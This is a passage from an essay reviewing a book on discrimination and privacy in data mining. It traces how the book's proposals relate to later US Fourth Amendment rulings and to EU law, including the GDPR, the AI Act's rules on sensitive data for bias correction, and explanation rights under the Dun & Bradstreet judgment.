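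**Feedback.** Zarsky asks more of the government in this segment than in any other, because it would have to conduct studies to produce new information as well as release what it already has. He knew of no policy that required such studies, but the Department of Homeland Security sometimes assessed how its programs affected civil liberties and minorities, and he proposes building on those assessments. He expects shame to work especially well here. Earlier in the chapter he is less confident of this, because the public has no settled view of how many false alarms are too many.

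Measuring the errors may be harder than persuading officials to publish them. Officials learn about false alarms by questioning people the system flagged, but they learn about missed offenders only by checking people it cleared. A tax authority can do this by auditing a random sample of returns, but terrorists are so rare that random checks at airports would probably find none. The public would therefore learn much less from feedback about the programs that worry Zarsky most.

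### Whether disclosure makes a decision fair

In *It's Not Privacy, and it's Not Fair* (2013), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan argue that neither transparency nor control over personal data cures unfair classification. Their main example is online advertising. A system can put women at a disadvantage whether or not they agreed to the use of their data. Like the book's editors, Dwork and Mulligan note that privacy rules can make bias harder to find. Publishing an algorithm may help people understand it, but they think many algorithms are too complex for transparency alone to root out bias.

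They suggest that people outside the system, such as policymakers, should define who counts as similar and must therefore receive similar treatment. Test cases could then show whether the system complies. They would combine this with more transparency and a right for people to see their own profiles.

Zarsky concedes much of this at the end of his chapter. He calls transparency a partial response to error, discrimination and the spread of data mining to new purposes, and says people must also ask whether a government should have such a powerful tool. The objection is strongest against his proposals on datasets and code, which would not show how the system treats different groups. The studies of minorities he proposes would show this, but finding a disparity doesn't correct it. For that, Zarsky relies mainly on embarrassment and political pressure, which may do little for an unpopular minority.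 Dwork and Mulligan would set a standard in advance, though somebody would still have to choose among conflicting ideas of fairness.

### Data mining as a search

In *Data Mining as Search* (2013), Zarsky considers limits on the analysis itself. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant to search. Zarsky expected American courts not to treat data mining as a search if the government had obtained the data lawfully, because the courts assumed that people gave up most of their claim to privacy when they handed over their data. He asks whether the reasons for restricting searches apply to data mining anyway. He assumes that data mining works, to set aside the problem of errors.

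One reason is that searches feel intrusive, even when nobody enters a home. People may be disturbed to learn that a computer predicts behavior they have kept secret or have not recognized in themselves. Others would rather have a computer go through their files than a prejudiced officer. The theory therefore depends on public opinion, which Zarsky thinks is nearly impossible to survey properly, although he cites survey evidence that supports the theory. If anxiety is the problem, he suggests more transparency, so that people understand the process and fear it less. That might calm them, but the government would still analyze their data as before.

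Restrictions on searches also keep officials from having too much power. This purpose is harder to invoke against data mining, because the law already checked that power when the government collected the data. Zarsky answers with the "mosaic theory", the idea that many harmless facts can together reveal what none of them reveals alone. A trip to a pharmacy means little, but a year of trips, purchases and phone calls may reveal an illness. On this theory, the case for restricting data mining gets stronger as data mining gets better. The remedy is to confine it to the tasks that most need it, with technical safeguards and close supervision, so that officials do not use a counterterrorism tool to find parents who owe child support.

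Judges also limit searches to prevent fishing expeditions, in which officials go through the belongings of people they do not suspect in the hope of finding something. Data mining does this to whole populations. But if officials may analyze lawfully collected data however they like, they are not intruding on anyone, and the objection to fishing expeditions fails. Zarsky therefore borrows a proposal from the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, who would judge searches on a sliding scale. A very small intrusion on each person could then be disproportionate if it affects millions of people and the benefit is doubtful. The government could respond by doing less data mining or by using anonymized records. Using anonymized records is hard to reconcile with the book's final chapter, in which Zarsky and his co-editors argue that anonymity is a failing safeguard.

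### From the mosaic theory to two hours of location data

A federal appeals court adopted the mosaic theory in 2010, in a case about a GPS device that police had attached to a car. The Supreme Court decided the appeal in *United States v. Jones* (2012), shortly before the book appeared. All nine justices found that the police had conducted a search, but the majority relied on the officers' physical trespass on the car. According to the Court's account in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), five justices in *Jones* wrote separately that long-term tracking invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a majority applied that reasoning to phones in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of location records from a phone company. This came close to the mosaic theory, because the justices were concerned with the record of a person's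 movements as a whole. They left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

The Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie* on June 29, 2026. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and the police did not know who he was. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its location records for phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, reasoned that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of the amount of information, and that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or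 a political rally.

Under the mosaic theory, small pieces of information are harmless until somebody puts enough of them together. After *Chatrie*, people who challenge police access to their phone's location records no longer need to show that the police put enough pieces together. But part of the theory's reasoning survives, because the U.S. Supreme Court was also troubled that the police could choose which two hours to examine from a record of nearly everything a person had done.

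These three rulings leave Zarsky's question open because they concern how the police obtained data, while he asks what the government may do with data it already holds lawfully. But the rulings do reduce the amount of data the government can acquire without a warrant. American courts had long held that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company, and Zarsky's account of the law assumed this rule. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, on the Privacy + Security Blog (2026), thinks the justices are now narrowing the rule until it hardly ever applies.

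*Chatrie* also left the fishing problem unresolved. A geofence warrant starts with a place and no suspect, so it covers everyone who was nearby. The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least its later stages were invalid, because officers could decide for themselves whom to examine more closely. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

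Even if courts treated data mining as a search, a warrant might protect people less than Zarsky's comparison implies. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, with a median review time of three minutes. The approval rate alone proves little, since officers may apply only when they have a good case. The short review time is more worrying, because a judge could hardly assess a complicated predictive model in three minutes.

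### Groups that no law protects

All four editors return to discrimination in the final chapter. They expect some models to hide familiar forms of it behind proxies, but in those cases lawyers at least know which groups to look for. The editors are less sure what to do about the scattered new groups they fear data mining will create. They argue that anti-discrimination law developed to counter prejudice and to bring isolated groups back into society, and that neither aim fits people who have never met and face no prejudice.

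Suppose several lenders and insurers independently find that people who shop at night are bad risks. A nurse on night shifts might be refused a loan and then an insurance policy without learning why, or that others had the same experience. The audits proposed elsewhere in the book would probably miss this, because Pedreschi and colleagues' software starts with a group an analyst has already named, and Zarsky's feedback studies test for effects on minorities. An auditor would have to compare many companies' decisions to find people whom they all reject for the same reason. Even then, the prediction might be accurate, and somebody would have to decide whether using it was fair. The editors accept that such a model may identify real differences between people, in which case they say the objection must be that society considers those differences irrelevant or that acting on them does social harm.

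They still advise caution about banning data mining. The editors speculate that elites may be encouraging fear of it to keep the human discretion that favors them, in which case scholars who criticize it could be "merely pawns in a much greater game". The editors give no evidence for this, and the harms that critics describe could be real even if elites have these motives. Automation also may not threaten elites, since they often run the organizations that decide what the software measures and whom it screens.

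## How the book was cited and how its proposals have fared in European law

No published review of the book is known, so the best evidence of its reception is the works that cite it. Scholars often cite single chapters, so citations of the whole book show only part of its use.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017), Paul de Laat asks whether transparency can make organizations answerable for their algorithms. He cites the book as a whole and the chapters by Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer, by Kamiran and Žliobaitė, and by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy. He describes their methods for correcting data and models and repeats the finding that deleting sensitive attributes does not work. He adds that an organization should have to report what it did about bias when it built its model.

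De Laat's account of how bias enters the data relies on an American law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. They discuss prejudiced labels, unrepresentative samples, features too coarse to tell people apart, and proxies. The first three closely match the three situations in Calders and Žliobaitė's chapter, which Barocas and Selbst cite when discussing features. Part of the book's technical argument therefore reached lawyers through their article.

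### Zarsky's other article of 2013

De Laat also refers to Zarsky's *Transparent Predictions*, a long article published in the *University of Illinois Law Review* in 2013. The cited pages fall between 1523 and 1560, so they can't be from the book, which has 370 pages. The article overlaps with Zarsky's chapter on transparency, since both divide prediction into stages and discuss the reasons for disclosure. Counting citations of the article as citations of the book will overstate the book's influence.

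The article also discusses the arguments against transparency that Zarsky left for later in the chapter, chiefly evasion and stigma. If the authorities reveal that they treat a religion or an ethnic background as a sign of danger, people who share it will feel singled out and be trusted less by others. Among other remedies for stigma, de Laat suggests correcting the model with methods like those in the book's computer science chapters. He doubts that this would reassure anyone, because the methods are hard to explain to the public.

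De Laat rejects Zarsky's method of matching each reason for transparency to particular stages of prediction. He calls it "a futile exercise" because nobody can judge a model without knowing what data went into it. He would start by disclosing everything to everyone and then consider the objections, but those objections lead him to treat the stages differently too. He keeps datasets from the public to protect privacy, and models mainly to prevent evasion and stigma and to respect companies' property claims. This is close to Zarsky's method in reverse, which suggests that the division into stages is more useful than de Laat allows.

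Their conclusions differ most over how to treat the person a model singles out. De Laat would give oversight bodies full access and let each person obtain an explanation of the decision made about them. He accepts that this might help a few people evade the system later, but points out that evasion also means giving something up. A tax evader who learns that large charitable donations attract auditors can stop giving, but loses whatever the donations were worth to him. Some researchers were designing models that anticipate such moves, and in early tests on spam these models did somewhat better than fixed ones.

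Zarsky, whose chapters in the book had concentrated on governments, carried its themes into later articles. In *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, he responded to the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who had written about secret scoring systems. The article addresses the worry that a small, powerful group can score much of the public by rules that nobody else understands and treat similar people differently.

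In *Incompatible: The GDPR in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Zarsky returned to the editors' argument that the traditional safeguards were failing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law that replaced the 1995 directive. Zarsky argued that its rules on purpose specification, data minimization, sensitive data and automated decisions do not fit large-scale data analysis. He predicted that the rules would either soon become irrelevant or make analysis less efficient and hold back innovation in Europe.

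### The limits on data that the GDPR kept

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept the principle that the editors thought was losing its meaning. It retains the directive's wording on purposes and limits organizations to the data those purposes require. Its list of factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one resembles the Article 29 Working Party's 2013 list. The clause that the Working Party wanted deleted does not appear in its original form in the final text. An organization that wants to use data for an incompatible purpose generally needs consent or a specific law that permits it.

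The GDPR makes an exception for statistics, subject to safeguards. A retailer can study old purchase records to learn which products sell together, even if it collected the records to deliver orders. But according to the regulation's recitals (the legislators' explanatory notes), an organization relying on this exception may not use the results in decisions about particular people. So the exception would not cover the insurer that applies a group profile to John and his white car.

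Finocchiaro and Ricci's proposal has fared better than van der Sloot's. The GDPR contains a right to erasure, with exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. It does not require van der Sloot's minimum dataset, but it lets people demand that an organization complete an incomplete record about them. That would help the customer whose record shows an unpaid bill but not that the charge was disputed.

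The editors doubted that purpose limitation worked in practice but expected legislators to keep it anyway, so its survival does not prove them wrong. Amendments to the GDPR now under negotiation are a better test of their argument. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced on 21 October 2026 that it had agreed on its position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would allow organizations to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many AI companies already rely on this ground, but its use for training has been legally contested.

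The European Commission's original proposal, as described in Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, would require an organization to show that it needs the data, weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, minimize the data, be transparent and let anyone object unconditionally. The Council's position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization (replacing names with codes), White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026) objects in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council would often make data easier to use at the expense of data protection. None of this is law yet, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

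An organization that relies on legitimate interest can process data without consent, but it must still state a purpose. If companies may give "developing AI" as that purpose, the result will be close to what the editors predicted when they imagined companies collecting data "for data mining purposes". This would also weaken data minimization, which depends on the purpose. A bank that wants to detect card fraud does not need its customers' medical records, but almost any text or image might help to train a general-purpose model. The editors' argument is much stronger against collecting data to train such models than against collecting it to detect fraud.

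### Permission to use sensitive data against bias

The editors noticed that an auditor looking for ethnic discrimination may need to know people's ethnicity, but they left this problem unsolved. The GDPR makes the problem serious because it generally forbids the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, political opinions and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to process these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

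In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The exception now also covers organizations that use high-risk systems (deployers), and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators explain in a recital that bias can arise in these cases too, for example when an authority uses software to assess permit applications. They call detecting and correcting bias a "substantial public interest". The change is compatible with the book's technical argument but does not show that the book influenced the legislators.

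Several conditions apply:

- The organization must be unable to do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data.
- It must limit reuse, protect the data with current security methods such as pseudonymization, and control and document who has access.
- It may not pass the data to anyone else.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
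- Its records must explain why it needed sensitive data.

The Commission had proposed allowing the processing where it was "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the requirement that it be strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that both the Council and the Parliament insisted on the stricter test, which prevailed. The European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026) that it had approved the whole law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

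Nine rights groups, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), still object to the exception. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they argue that it normalizes feeding highly sensitive data into AI systems. They consider pseudonymization weak protection because AI tools can now often identify the people behind the codes. They worry most about systems outside the high-risk category, where regulators will find it harder to notice misuse because most of the Act's other requirements do not apply. This last objection is serious, because an organization must document its reasons for using the data, but nobody may ever read them if no authority is watching the system.

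The exception matters less for gender than for ethnicity, because gender is not one of the GDPR's special categories. Kamiran and colleagues' experiments on the income gap between men and women would not have needed it. The bank in Calders and Žliobaitė's example, which turned down Asian applicants by postcode, would need the exception to check its decisions against the applicants' recorded ethnicity, but would first have to consider whether other data would do. Pedreschi and colleagues' method of combining refusals by postcode with census figures might be enough to detect a problem, and if so, the bank could not collect its applicants' ethnicity for that purpose.

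The duty to delete also makes some of the book's corrections easier to use than others. An analyst who reweighs training records needs the sensitive attribute while building the model and can delete it afterwards. Verwer and Calders' separate thresholds require it for every new applicant as long as the model is in use, which is hard to reconcile with an exceptional and temporary permission. The editors expected new forms of discrimination to appear as old ones were detected, but after deletion, an auditor who returns a year later may have to collect the data again.

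The exception already allows organizations to use sensitive data to test for discrimination, but for now the AI Act does not require any of them to do so. Most are covered by the broader part of Article 4a, which states that they do not have to look for bias. Motor insurers, for example, fall under this part because the Act's high-risk list includes life and health insurance but not car insurance. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but the European Parliament and Council also postponed that obligation from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

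The proposed changes to the GDPR would add another exception, for sensitive data that remain in an AI dataset because removing them is impossible or disproportionately difficult. This has little to do with the book's argument, since Calders and his colleagues wanted to keep sensitive data deliberately, to correct the model.

### What people can find out about a decision

Zarsky wanted governments to use interpretable models while keeping the factors in them secret. By 2017 the first part had become harder to do. As de Laat explains, anyone can follow a single decision tree, but many newer methods combine the results of hundreds of trees, each trained on a slightly different sample, so no single tree explains the decision. Neural networks are even harder to interpret. Like Zarsky, de Laat would give up some accuracy for models that people can understand, but he also considers tools that explain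 a finished model. One such tool estimates how much a rejected applicant's details would have to change for the application to succeed.

De Laat thought European law already supported him, and cited a passage in the GDPR about a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". That passage is in a recital, which is not binding by itself, and lawyers argued for years over whether the right existed. The EU Court of Justice settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that rating.

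The judges based their answer on a binding article, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. They held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form she can understand. The agency cannot meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula, but it may be able to do so by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is roughly what the tool de Laat describes would do. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

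The customer therefore gets more than the traveler in Zarsky's chapter, who has no right to an explanation. The two cases are not quite parallel, because Zarsky was writing about governments. A separate EU directive governs data that the police use to fight crime. Tax authorities generally fall under the GDPR, but member states may restrict people's rights where this is necessary to protect tax collection. European law thus still accepts his argument for secrecy as an exception that a government has to justify. A credit agency, by contrast, can't simply assume that its customers would misuse an explanation.

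The judgment would also help the night-shift nurse whose loan application a lender rejects because she shops at two in the morning, provided the decision is automated and affects her significantly. She could learn that her shopping hours had counted against her and object that they reflect her job. She would still not know whether other lenders used the same factor or how many other people had been refused loans because of it.
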